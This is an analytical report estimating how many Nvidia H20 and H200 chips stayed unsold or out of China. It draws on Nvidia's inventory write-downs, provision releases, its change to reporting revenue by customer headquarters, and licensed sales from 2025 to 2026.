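Revenue figures cover only the H20s that Nvidia sold. When the licence requirement arrived in April 2025, the company had H20s in stock and parts on order for more. It recorded a $4.5 billion loss on this stock and these orders, which gives a rough idea of how many H20s had not yet reached customers in China or anywhere else. Converting the loss into a number of chips requires assumptions, mainly about what an H20 cost to make.

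### From a $5.5 billion warning to a $4.5 billion charge

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both notices in a Form 8-K. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned that its results for the quarter, which would end in less than two weeks, would include up to about $5.5 billion of charges for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

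Nvidia did not indicate in the filing how many licences the government might grant, Nellis reported for Reuters. A company writes down inventory when it no longer expects to sell it for what it cost, so Nvidia would have recorded a smaller charge on the same chips if it had expected plenty of licences.

Nvidia could also try to sell the H20 elsewhere. Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, thought this was unlikely to work because the chip had only about 14% of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end model, according to Mobile World Live. Customers outside China could usually buy the better chip.

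Nvidia reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter and said it was lower than the earlier figure because it had reused some materials, without specifying which. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and H200, so parts such as memory could plausibly have gone into those chips. The $1.0 billion difference is only a loose guide to how much Nvidia reused, because the earlier figure was an upper limit.

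### How a write-down works

The $4.5 billion is based on what the chips cost Nvidia, not what they would have sold for. Under US accounting rules, a company normally values its inventory at what it cost to make or buy, and writes that value down if it expects to recover less. An inventory write-down raises the cost of revenue and so lowers gross profit, which is revenue minus that cost, but it doesn't change revenue.

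Suppose an H20 costs $6,000 to make and sells for $12,000. Nvidia writes the chip down to zero in one quarter and sells it in a later one.

| Event | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sale, with no write-down | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Write-down to zero | $0 | $6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Later sale of the written-down chip | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

The later sale earns $6,000 more gross profit than an ordinary one because Nvidia has already recorded the cost of the chip. That extra $6,000 is the provision release. Over the two quarters, gross profit on the chip totals $6,000, as it would in an ordinary sale. Accounting rules don't let a company raise the value of written-down inventory just because its prospects have improved, so the US decision to license some H20s in August 2025 did not by itself reverse any of the charge.

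Only $1.9 billion of the charge was for stock Nvidia already held. The other $2.6 billion, about 58% of the total, was for purchase obligations, meaning goods it had ordered from suppliers but not received, and no longer expected to need. If Nvidia has agreed to buy $2 million of memory for H20s, and can't cancel the order or use the memory in another product, it records the $2 million as a loss straight away, even if the supplier hasn't made the memory yet.

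Dividing the $4.5 billion charge by the H20's price undercounts the chips, because the charge is based on cost, which is well below price. At $12,000 each, the division gives 375,000 H20s. The charge also understates the sales Nvidia stood to lose. If H20s cost half their price to make, the goods behind the charge would have sold for $9.0 billion.

### Two counts of unsold H20s

To estimate the number of chips, the charge has to be divided by the average write-down per chip:

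units = W ÷ w,

where W is the charge and w is the write-down per chip. Nvidia hasn't published w, but it gave a clue in its results for the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported that its sale of about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China had released $180 million of earlier provisions. The release was 28% of the sale price.

If the $180 million was the full cost of the chips in that sale, an H20 with a price of $12,000 cost about $3,323 to make, and the charge covers

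$4.5 billion ÷ $3,323 ≈ 1.35 million H20s.

If an H20 instead cost half its price, or $6,000, the charge covers 750,000.

| Part of the charge | Amount | At $3,323 each | At $6,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock on hand | $1.9bn | 572,000 | 317,000 |
| Purchase obligations | $2.6bn | 782,000 | 433,000 |
| Total | $4.5bn | 1,354,000 | 750,000 |

These figures are in H20 equivalents, not finished chips. Even the stock on hand probably included raw materials and half-built products. If memory makes up a third of the cost of an H20, surplus memory for 300,000 chips adds as much to the charge as 100,000 complete chips.

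#### Why the counts are so far apart

A cost of 28% of the price would give the H20 a gross margin of 72%, close to the margin on Nvidia's business as a whole. (The company's gross margin for the April quarter was 60.5%, but would have been about 71% without the H20 charge.) A 72% margin seems too high for the H20. Epoch AI estimates that it sold for less than half as much as an H100, and Nvidia had reduced its computing speed without cutting back on its memory. If the two chips cost similar amounts to make, cost must be a much larger share of the H20's price than of the H100's.

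But if an H20 cost Nvidia half its price, and Nvidia had written down every chip in the $650 million sale to zero, the release should have been $325 million. Some of the chips may never have been written down. At $12,000 each, the sale covered about 54,000 chips, and full write-downs on 30,000 of them would produce a release of $180 million. Nvidia may also have spent money after April on finishing and testing the chips, which would be a new cost and so not part of the release. In both cases, the true write-down per finished chip would be more than $3,323, and the estimate of 1.35 million chips would be too high.

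A partial write-down would have the opposite implication. Suppose each chip cost $6,000 and Nvidia reduced its value to $2,677 because it expected to recover part of the cost. The write-down would then be $3,323 per chip, and 1.35 million would be the right count even though the chip cost half its price. The calculation depends on how much value Nvidia removed from each chip, which equals the cost only if Nvidia wrote the chip down to zero.

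Nvidia's published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct. The lower count seems more likely to me because the H20 had no obvious market outside China in April 2025, so Nvidia had little reason to keep much of the chips' value on its books.

The H20's price is also uncertain. With Epoch AI's range of $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, the two cases give a range of about 690,000 to 1.6 million chips. The cost share contributes more to that spread than the price, because 50% is 1.8 times 28%, while the highest price is only 1.3 times the lowest. The customer outside China may also have received a discount. If so, $180 million was less than 28% of the usual price, and the upper estimate would be above 1.6 million.

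#### Comparing the counts with sales and supply

The goods behind the charge were worth $9.0 billion at the price Chinese customers had been paying if they cost Nvidia half that price, or $16.3 billion if they cost 28% of it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the April quarter, so the lower figure is about two quarters of sales and the higher figure about three and a half. Either is possible, because Nvidia builds products ahead of expected demand and has sometimes faced lead times of more than 12 months, and its Chinese customers had been increasing their orders.

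The higher count is less plausible as a number of finished chips. At 28 chips per wafer, 1.35 million H20s would need about 48,000 wafers. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is nearly half of TSMC's total advanced packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia could hardly have used that much capacity for unsold H20s while also meeting demand for its other chips. The count makes more sense if a large part of it represents memory and other components still on order.

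A remark by Kress, the finance chief, provides a rough check on the stock. She said in August 2025 that Nvidia could earn as much as $5 billion from H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). At $12,000 each, that would be about 417,000 chips. To deliver that many within three months, Nvidia would have needed most of them to be finished or nearly finished already. Adding the 54,000 it had already sold outside China gives 471,000, which is between the two estimates for stock on hand, 317,000 and 572,000.

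The comparison is loose. Kress was forecasting sales, which also depended on licences and on what Chinese companies wanted to buy. Some of the parts on order in April had also probably arrived by August. Nvidia's liability for excess purchase obligations, which covers all its products, fell from $4.3 billion in April to $2.8 billion in October, despite about $0.2 billion of new charges. Settling with a supplier for less than the full amount produces a provision release, but releases of every kind totalled only $0.9 billion over those two quarters. Nvidia must therefore have cleared much of the liability in another way, most likely by paying for the goods, so it could have received parts for more H20s without recording another charge.

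### Evidence of chips that stayed out of China

Nvidia removes a chip from its inventory and records the revenue when control of the chip passes to a customer. No Chinese company had therefore bought the written-down chips as of 27 April 2025, and they were not among the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the April quarter or the roughly 1.5 million that Epoch AI estimates it had sold since early 2024.

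The write-down is stronger evidence than the regional table because it concerns a particular product and doesn't depend on where a customer is based or receives its invoices. But it shows who owned the chips, not where they were. Nvidia could still own an unsold H20 in a Hong Kong warehouse. The charge also leaves out H20s that distributors and server makers had bought from Nvidia but not yet resold, since Nvidia had already counted those as revenue.

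Nvidia's disclosures give little sign that it exaggerated the loss. A company can benefit from writing down too much, because later sales of the same inventory then look unusually profitable, but the $180 million release from H20s in the July quarter was only 4% of the charge. Nvidia had also given a higher estimate in April and then reduced it, which doesn't fit well with an attempt to make the loss look as large as possible.

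The write-down is particularly useful for correcting estimates based on production. Suppose an analyst estimates from packaging and memory supplies that Nvidia had made 2.0 million H20s by April 2025. If 400,000 finished chips were still in stock, customers had received 1.6 million. The analyst should subtract only the finished chips, not the full 750,000 or 1.35 million equivalents, because the production estimate doesn't include chips that Nvidia never built.

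An estimate based on revenue already excludes unsold chips, so subtracting them would make the estimate too low.

### Why a release doesn't show that chips reached China

A later provision release is not reliable evidence that the unsold H20s eventually went to China. The first release, $180 million in the July 2025 quarter, came entirely from a sale to a customer based outside China, and Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers that quarter.

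The release added $180 million to gross profit, and the sale added about $650 million to revenue. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the release as "a $180 million benefit to the topline", meaning revenue. Dividing $180 million by $12,000 per chip would give 15,000 chips instead of 54,000. Nvidia had reported the release's effect on profit, stating that its adjusted gross margin of 72.7% would have been 72.3% without it.

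The sale also shows that some H20s did sell outside China, which Windsor had doubted. But the 54,000 chips were only about 7% of the lower count of unsold H20s and 4% of the higher one.

Most releases are harder to interpret because Nvidia usually reports one figure for all its products. That figure combines sales of written-down stock with settlements of purchase obligations, so some of it may come from a supplier agreeing to accept less money rather than from chip sales.

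| Quarter to | Provision releases, all products | What Nvidia disclosed about H20s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $436m | $4.6bn of sales before the licence requirement |
| July 2025 | $501m | $180m release, from a sale outside China |
| October 2025 | $366m | "Insignificant" sales |

H20s accounted for 36% of the releases in the July quarter. They cannot have accounted for all $366 million of the releases in the October quarter. At $3,323 per chip, that would mean 110,000 H20s, and Nvidia's description of its H20 sales that quarter rules out anything close to that number.

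### Licensed H20 sales after August 2025

Nvidia reported in November 2025 that it had so far earned about $50 million under the H20 licences the US granted in August. That is 1% of the $5 billion that Kress had thought possible and, at $12,000 per chip, represents around 4,200 chips.

The shortfall had more to do with pressure from Beijing than with Nvidia's supply. Gordon writes that Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials were pushing companies, especially those with government links, to stop buying Nvidia chips. Officials had questioned whether the chips were a security risk. Nvidia strongly denied that they contained back doors.

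H20 sales in the October quarter were $50 million, less than 2% of the $2.97 billion Nvidia received from customers based in China. The 48% share from the April quarter was therefore no longer a reliable way to estimate H20 sales.

The licensed sales would have produced a very small release. If the write-down was between 28% and 50% of the price, selling $50 million of written-down H20s would release $14 million to $25 million. That is at most 7% of the company's releases in the October quarter, too small to detect in the total.

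Together, the sale outside China and the licensed sales came to about $700 million, or 58,000 chips, which is less than 8% of even the lower count of unsold H20s. Unless Nvidia made other sales that it didn't disclose, more than nine-tenths of the goods covered by the charge were still unsold in November 2025, had gone into other products, or had never become H20s.

### The H200 charge

Nvidia recorded a similar but much smaller charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 for the H200, which the US had by then licensed for sale to particular Chinese customers. Nvidia said the charge covered excess inventory and purchase obligations after demand for the chip had fallen.

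The same method gives a rough count of H200s, assuming a price of $25,000 each and a cost between 25% and 50% of that price. The low percentage is the average across all of Nvidia's sales in those six months, and the high one is the same as that used earlier.

| Cost as a share of price | Cost per H200 | H200 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $6,250 | 64,000 |
| 50% | $12,500 | 32,000 |

Rounding makes both counts less certain, since $0.4 billion could mean anything from $350 million to $450 million. Nvidia divided the H20 charge between inventory and purchase obligations but didn't do so for this one, so the number of finished chips could be much smaller.

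The H200 charge is weaker evidence about China than the H20 charge. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers and had few other buyers for it. Nvidia could sell the H200 almost anywhere, so if a Chinese customer didn't take an order, it might have sold those chips to someone else without recording a loss. Nvidia may therefore have hoped to sell many more H200s in China than the charge suggests.

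A write-down is evidence about a company's position on the date it is recorded, and chips that are unsold then can still reach China later. Nvidia made some licensed H200 shipments to China after it recorded the charge, and these may have included written-down chips. The charge therefore does not show that 32,000 to 64,000 H200s had stayed out of China by the end of July 2026.

Provision releases are also weak evidence of H200 sales to China. They totalled $177 million across all products in the July 2026 quarter. If all of that had come from H200s written down by $6,250 each, Nvidia would have sold about 28,000 of them that quarter. But Nvidia didn't report how much of the total came from H200s, and a sale to any country would have produced the same release.

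In November 2026, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). If Nvidia keeps to this, any release from its remaining stock of H20s or H200s must come from a sale outside China or a settlement with a supplier.

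## The switch from billing address to customer headquarters

Hopper chips made up very little of Nvidia's reported China revenue between August 2025 and July 2026, but that revenue rose from $2.97 billion in the quarter ending October 2025 to $7.88 billion in the quarter ending July 2026. Working out what the extra money was for requires knowing whose purchases Nvidia counts as Chinese, a definition it changed in late 2025.

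### The new basis

Nvidia began reporting regional revenue by customer headquarters in its report for the quarter to October 2025, the third quarter of fiscal 2026. In a footnote to the regional table, it explained that a billing location was often only where a customer centralised its invoices, and that the products "were almost always shipped elsewhere". It believed headquarters would give "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue".

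This criticism of billing locations is fair, but it also applies to headquarters, since few companies run their data centres at head office. Reporting by shipping location would have dealt with the problem more directly, and Nvidia did not explain why it chose headquarters. The change also removed Singapore from the table, ten months after US politicians had cited its 22% share as a sign of possible diversion, though Nvidia did not give that as a reason.

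Nvidia first described the new basis as the location of "the customers' headquarters". This left some doubt about whether "customers" meant the companies that buy from Nvidia or the companies that end up with the product. By July 2026 Nvidia had clarified that it meant "direct customers".

The later wording seems to clarify the basis rather than change it again, because the figures stayed the same. Subtracting the October quarter from the nine-month total in the 2025 report gives $13,644 million for China in the first half of fiscal 2026. The July 2026 report lists the same amount, and the other three lines of the table also match to the million.

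#### The Taiwan footnote

Nvidia added a second footnote about Taiwan, where many AI server makers are based. Nvidia estimated that 86% of Data Center revenue from Taiwan-based customers in the October 2025 quarter was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for all of fiscal 2026 was 76%. If Data Center revenue made up a steady fraction of Taiwan revenue, the average for the other three quarters was about 71%.

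If the estimate in Nvidia's footnote is right, Chinese companies obtained at most about $10.2 billion of its data-centre products through Taiwanese manufacturers in fiscal 2026. Revenue from Taiwan-based customers was $42.3 billion that year, and 24% of the data-centre portion went to end customers outside the United States and Europe. The $10.2 billion ceiling assumes that all of the revenue was for data-centre products. The real amount was probably far lower, because the 24% also covers Taiwan itself, Japan, South Korea, South-East Asia and the Middle East.

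Nvidia's July 2026 table omits this footnote, although revenue from Taiwan-based customers had almost doubled since October, to $27.0 billion. If 14% to 24% of that revenue was for end customers outside the United States and Europe, those customers accounted for $3.8 billion to $6.5 billion in the quarter.

None of these reports has an equivalent footnote for China. Nvidia evidently has the data to estimate where a region's direct customers sell their products, but it hasn't published an estimate of how much its Chinese customers resell abroad or install in their own foreign data centres.

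### China revenue on both bases

Since Nvidia recast its earlier figures, it is possible to compare the two bases for the same periods.

| Period | Billing location | Headquarters location | Difference | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 | $10.3bn | $12.3bn | $2.0bn | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $17.1bn | $25.0bn | $7.9bn | 46% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $5.42bn | $8.14bn | $2.73bn | 50% |
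| Quarter to April 2025 | $5.52bn | $9.66bn | $4.14bn | 75% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $2.77bn | $3.99bn | $1.22bn | 44% |

The headquarters figure for April 2025 comes from subtracting the July quarter from the half-year total.

The difference between the columns is the result of two opposite adjustments:

difference = A − F,

where A is revenue from Chinese companies that Nvidia billed outside China, and F is revenue from foreign companies that it billed inside China. F can't be negative, so A must be at least as large as the difference. In the April 2025 quarter, then, Nvidia billed Chinese companies for at least $4.1 billion of products at addresses outside China. If it also billed foreign manufacturers for $1 billion at addresses in Shenzhen or Hong Kong, the amount was $5.1 billion.

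Switching from billing address to customer headquarters raises the revenue figure by 20% to 75%, so one basis can't be reliably converted to the other. Nvidia didn't publish a billing figure for the October 2025 quarter. Applying that range to its $2.97 billion of headquarters revenue gives an estimate of $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion.

#### Joining the two series

A chart that uses the figures Nvidia first published for each period will switch partway from billing address to customer headquarters, so it can show revenue rising where a consistent basis would show it falling.

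| Comparison | With the bases mixed | By headquarters throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026 | $17.1bn to $19.7bn, up 15% | $25.0bn to $19.7bn, down 21% |
| July to October quarter, 2025 | $2.77bn to $2.97bn, up 7% | $3.99bn to $2.97bn, down 25% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies fell by more than $5 billion in the year the United States restricted the H20. Comparing a billing-address figure with a headquarters figure makes it look as if Nvidia's business with China grew. A longer series should use the recast figures, which begin with fiscal 2024, and show a break before them.

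#### Where Nvidia billed the H20s

Comparing the two bases also gives some evidence that part of the H20 revenue from Chinese customers was billed outside China. Between the April and July quarters of 2025, H20 sales to Chinese customers fell from $4.6 billion to zero, but revenue billed to China fell by only $2.75 billion.

If Nvidia had billed all of those H20s to China, its other revenue billed there would have had to grow by about $1.85 billion in one quarter. Revenue outside Data Center grew by only $0.70 billion worldwide. Even if all that growth had been in China, networking and other data-centre products would have had to account for the other $1.15 billion.

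It seems more likely that Nvidia billed at least $1 billion worth of the H20s outside China. That would fit the commentator kakashiii111's estimate of H20 purchases through Singapore, although the invoices could have gone to other countries as well. The H20's share of revenue billed to China that quarter would then be well below 83%, because that figure assumes Nvidia billed every H20 to China.

### Where Singapore's revenue went

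Nvidia's revenue breakdown by customer headquarters has no separate line for Singapore. Comparing the original fiscal 2025 figures with the recast ones shows which other lines grew when Singapore's was removed.

| Region, fiscal 2025 | Billing location | Headquarters location | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $61.3bn | $77.5bn | +$16.2bn |
| Taiwan | $20.6bn | $23.6bn | +$3.0bn |
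| China (including Hong Kong) | $17.1bn | $25.0bn | +$7.9bn |
| Singapore and other | $31.6bn | $4.4bn | −$27.2bn |
| Total | $130.5bn | $130.5bn | $0 |

Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of the $31.6 billion in the fourth row. Most of the reclassified revenue came from US companies, as Nvidia had said of its Singapore invoices, but Chinese companies accounted for about 29% of the net change.

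These are net changes, and Nvidia hasn't published a table that traces revenue from each billing location to each headquarters, so readers can't tell how much of China's $7.9 billion had been in the Singapore line. Some of it may have come from Chinese companies with billing addresses in the United States, Taiwan or elsewhere.

The $4.4 billion of "other" revenue on the new basis covers every customer based outside the United States, Taiwan and China. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies based in those three places. For the July 2025 quarter, the minimum is $9.2 billion out of $10.2 billion, or 91%. Companies based in Singapore can therefore account for at most a small part of the revenue billed there.

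The recast figures don't show where the products went either. Products invoiced to a Chinese company in Singapore might have been for servers in Shanghai, Johor or Virginia.

### The quarter to July 2026

The same uncertainty makes the $7.88 billion of China revenue in the July 2026 quarter hard to interpret. Nvidia's shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China were under 1% of its $89.0 billion of Data Center revenue. The rest of the line was therefore at least

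$7.88 billion − 1% × $89.02 billion ≈ $6.99 billion.

This minimum holds however Nvidia classified the Hopper sales. If a US manufacturer had bought some of the chips and resold them in China, the table would list Nvidia's revenue from them under the United States, and even more of the revenue listed under China would have come from other sales.

Sales of products for personal computers, gaming, workstations and cars can't plausibly explain the whole $6.99 billion. Nvidia now reports these products together as Edge Computing, and it was free to sell many of them in China. But Edge Computing revenue was only $7.20 billion worldwide, so customers based in China would have had to account for at least 97% of it.

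Earlier quarters help to show how much it might explain.

| Quarter to | China revenue, by headquarters | Hopper sales to China | Remainder | Revenue outside Data Center, worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $9.66bn | $4.6bn | $5.06bn | $4.95bn |
| July 2025 | $3.99bn | None | $3.99bn | $5.65bn |
| October 2025 | $2.97bn | About $0.05bn | $2.92bn | $5.79bn |
| January 2026 | $3.06bn | Little or none | About $3.1bn | $5.81bn |
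| April 2026 | $4.55bn | None | $4.55bn | $6.37bn |
| July 2026 | $7.88bn | Under $0.89bn | Over $6.99bn | $7.20bn |

The lowest remainder, $2.92 billion in the October 2025 quarter, is the most useful. It was equal to about 50% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside Data Center. Chinese customers accounted for at most that share of the revenue, and probably less, because the remainder also included networking equipment.

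If Chinese customers again bought at most half of Edge Computing products in July 2026, those purchases account for up to $3.6 billion of the $6.99 billion. A 25% share, similar to the billing-based estimates for earlier years, would account for $1.8 billion. The remaining $3.4 billion to $5.2 billion must have been Data Center revenue from something other than Hopper shipments to China.

The share might have risen since October 2025. Nvidia reported strong sales of Blackwell workstations, and Chinese companies short of data-centre chips may have bought workstation GPUs as substitutes. But Edge Computing revenue grew by only $1.41 billion worldwide between the two quarters. If Chinese customers had accounted for all of that growth, on top of the whole October remainder, $2.7 billion would still be unexplained. That amount could be smaller only if customers in other countries had bought less.

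Nvidia doesn't break down the China line in a way that would identify these sales. Its disclosure of major customers doesn't identify them either, because a single customer must account for at least 10% of revenue to be included, and all of Nvidia's Chinese customers together accounted for 8%.

### Possible explanations for the rest

#### Networking equipment

Some of the unexplained revenue probably came from networking equipment. Chinese companies can use Nvidia's switches and cables to connect chips from other makers, so they have a reason to buy this equipment even when they can't buy Nvidia's best GPUs.

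Nvidia also faces regulatory pressure to keep supplying China. China conditionally approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and Chinese regulators have been asking whether Nvidia has met the conditions.

Nvidia's worldwide networking revenue was $10.98 billion in the quarter to January 2026. If it then grew as fast as total Data Center revenue, it reached about $15.7 billion in the July quarter. A Chinese share of 10% would be $1.6 billion. For networking sales alone to account for the unexplained amount, Chinese customers would have had to buy 21% to 33% of Nvidia's networking products. That seems too high, because much of this equipment goes into the same racks as Nvidia's newest GPUs, which it can't sell in China.

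#### Chinese manufacturers with foreign customers

Lenovo is a more likely source of large sums. The company is incorporated in Hong Kong, has main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, and sells computers and servers around the world. Nvidia doesn't name the companies it counts as Chinese, but Lenovo is very probably among them. If so, the GPUs Lenovo buys to build servers for customers outside China count toward Nvidia's reported China revenue.

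The headquarters basis makes this problem worse. When Nvidia used billing locations, an invoice to a Lenovo subsidiary in Europe or America would not have counted as China revenue. The same applies to gaming laptops and graphics cards, which is one reason to allow for a Chinese share of Edge Computing revenue as high as 50%.

The size of Lenovo's server business gives a rough test. In the year to March 2025, its server and storage division had revenue of about $14.5 billion, or $3.6 billion a quarter, including sales of many servers without AI chips. At that size, the division couldn't have bought $3.4 billion of Nvidia products in a quarter. But demand for AI servers has grown enormously since then. If the division's revenue had doubled and it had spent half of that on Nvidia parts, it would have bought $3.6 billion worth a quarter, enough to cover the lower estimate.

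Nvidia's other disclosures fit this explanation fairly well. Data Center revenue from the largest cloud companies grew by 13% between the April and July quarters, while revenue from other customers grew by 25%. Nvidia attributed that 25% growth partly to businesses and governments, which often buy from server makers. But China revenue grew by 73% over the same period, so Chinese manufacturers' business would have had to grow much faster than the market, or they would have had to receive a few unusually large orders.

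#### Chinese companies' own data centres abroad

Third, Chinese internet companies may have bought the equipment for data centres they were building outside China. This would matter most for estimates of China's computing power, because the companies would be using the chips themselves.

Chinese-owned companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips directly without a licence, wherever they take delivery. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia describes licences for H20 and H200 sales, but none for Blackwell chips going to Chinese companies abroad.

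The same obstacle applies to Lenovo if the US government treats it as a Chinese company. A Chinese owner can avoid the export rules in one case, when it buys chips in the United States for a data centre there, because the chips don't leave the country.

Purchases abroad don't easily explain the timing. NTD traced the opening for such purchases to the Commerce Department's announcement of May 2025, which came early in the July 2025 quarter. If Chinese companies had then started buying large numbers of chips directly from Nvidia, the remainder should have grown, but it fell from $5.06 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $2.92 billion in the October quarter. The drop may partly reflect smaller purchases after a period of stockpiling.

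The department restated the headquarters rule on 31 May 2026, five weeks into the July 2026 quarter. That should have discouraged direct purchases for the other eight weeks, yet the remainder rose more in that quarter than in any other. Nvidia may have delivered much of the equipment in the first five weeks, or buyers may have had licences that Nvidia didn't mention.

On balance, Chinese manufacturers' foreign sales, along with some networking equipment, seem to explain most of the unexplained revenue better than direct purchases by Chinese AI companies do, because those sales require fewer legal exceptions. But Nvidia's figures don't rule out several billion dollars of purchases for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. The two explanations also overlap, since a Chinese internet company might buy servers from Lenovo for a data centre in Malaysia.

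### Computing power outside China

A chip in Malaysia can do almost everything for a Chinese AI company that a chip in China can. Engineers in Beijing can send code and training data to the Malaysian data centre, train a model there, then download it and run it in China on H20s or Huawei chips. The company can also leave the model in Malaysia and serve Chinese users over the internet, with a slight delay.

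Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of the unexplained $3.4 billion to $5.2 billion was for Blackwell GPUs in Chinese companies' own data centres. At $40,000 each, that would buy 84,000 to 130,000 GPUs. If each could do the work of 2.3 H100s in training, a single quarter's purchases would equal about 190,000 to 300,000 H100s. By the same measure, the 1.5 million H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold up to April 2025 equal about 224,000 H100s.

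The true figure was probably much lower, but the comparison shows that a count of chips inside China could badly understate how many chips Chinese companies can use.

Chips abroad have drawbacks for those companies. The host country or the United States can cut off access, spare parts or software support, and a Chinese government agency may not want its data to leave China. Someone mainly worried about the Chinese military's use of AI might therefore care more about chips inside China, while someone trying to predict the next DeepSeek model should count chips in both places.

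The regional table is a poor guide to computing power abroad because the country it shows depends on how the Chinese company obtains it.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power in Malaysia | Where Nvidia reports the revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Buys GPUs from Nvidia | China |
| Buys servers from a Chinese manufacturer | China |
| Buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer | Taiwan |
| Rents from a local cloud company that bought servers from a US manufacturer | United States |
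| Rents from a local cloud company that bought GPUs from Nvidia | Other |

In the July 2026 quarter, customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $1.28 billion of Nvidia's revenue, reported as "other". Cloud companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, Europe and the Gulf must therefore get nearly all of their Nvidia hardware through server makers and other intermediaries based in the three named regions. When the cloud companies rent that hardware to Chinese companies, Nvidia has already recorded the revenue on a line that identifies neither the cloud company nor the user.

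### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 extends the licence requirement to this kind of renting when the computing power supplied is significant.

In August, Nvidia had warned investors about a bill with a similar purpose, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill could prohibit cloud companies from serving any company whose ultimate parent is based in China. It would restrict the cloud service rather than the chips, which the November rule covers. Nvidia thought the bill could also restrict server makers, and that the effect on its own business could be material.

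The rule could greatly reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power without reducing Nvidia's reported China revenue. If a Malaysian cloud company stops renting to a Chinese AI company and cancels an order for Taiwanese servers, the lost sale would reduce Nvidia's reported Taiwan revenue instead. Even Taiwan revenue might not fall, because Nvidia reported in August that supply was constrained, so another customer would probably take the chips.

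China revenue is more likely to fall if licences are refused where a Chinese manufacturer supplies the data centre. If Lenovo had been selling servers to cloud companies with Chinese users, and those companies could not get licences, Lenovo would buy fewer GPUs. Its sales to other foreign customers would continue as before.

The rule might also increase China revenue. Chinese companies that can no longer rent powerful chips abroad may buy more of the products Nvidia can still sell them, such as workstation GPUs and networking equipment to connect Chinese-made chips. A rise or fall in China revenue after November 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of whether companies were evading the rule or the rule was working.

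The first figures after the rule will be especially hard to interpret because Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China at about the same time. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the October 2026 quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The quarter to January 2027 also has an extra week, and its first 24 days came before the rule took effect.

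Suppose China revenue was $10 billion in the October quarter. Without the Hopper chips it would have been $7.6 billion, or $585 million a week. If Chinese companies kept buying everything else at that rate, China revenue in the 14-week January quarter would be $8.2 billion. It would appear to have dropped 18% just after the rule took effect, although the rule had changed nothing.

Nvidia's forecasts don't provide a baseline for separating these effects. For the October quarter, Nvidia assumed no "Data Center compute revenue from China", and it made a similar assumption for the January quarter. Nvidia seems to mean sales into the Chinese market, as it does when it says it is foreclosed from that market. If so, the forecasts would still include GPUs that Lenovo buys for servers in Europe, and Nvidia would report those sales as China revenue.

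## Licensed H200 sales in 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, having forecast no such revenue for that quarter. Like its figure for H20 sales in early 2025, the $2.4 billion covers one family of chips going to one destination, so it doesn't depend on where customers have their headquarters. It is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, published eleven days before Nvidia disclosed the figure, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. That many chips would be worth around $15 billion.

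### What the licences required

The US government began granting H200 licences in February 2026. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia wrote that the licences would allow it to ship "small amounts" to "specific China-based customers", which it didn't name. Reuters reported in May that the US had approved ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten companies bought their full allowance, they would buy a million H200s, or $25 billion worth at $25,000 each. Nvidia's phrase "small amounts" suggests that most of the licences covered far fewer than 100,000 chips.

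TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licences require an inspection in the United States before Nvidia ships the chip to the customer. Importing it for inspection incurs a 25% tariff. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and didn't expect to.

That makes a licensed sale much less profitable than an ordinary one. The comparison below assumes a price of $25,000, a cost of 25% to 50% of the price, and a tariff charged on the full price. The tariff would be smaller if customs officials valued the chips at less than the full price.

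| | Ordinary sale | Licensed sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of making the chip | $6,250 to $12,500 | $6,250 to $12,500 |
| Tariff | None | $6,250 |
| Gross profit | $12,500 to $18,750 | $6,250 to $12,500 |

The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be at most about $600 million, or 0.5% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. That is too little to detect in the company's overall gross margin.

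Buyers also needed permission from the Chinese government. China's National Development and Reform Commission considers each H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

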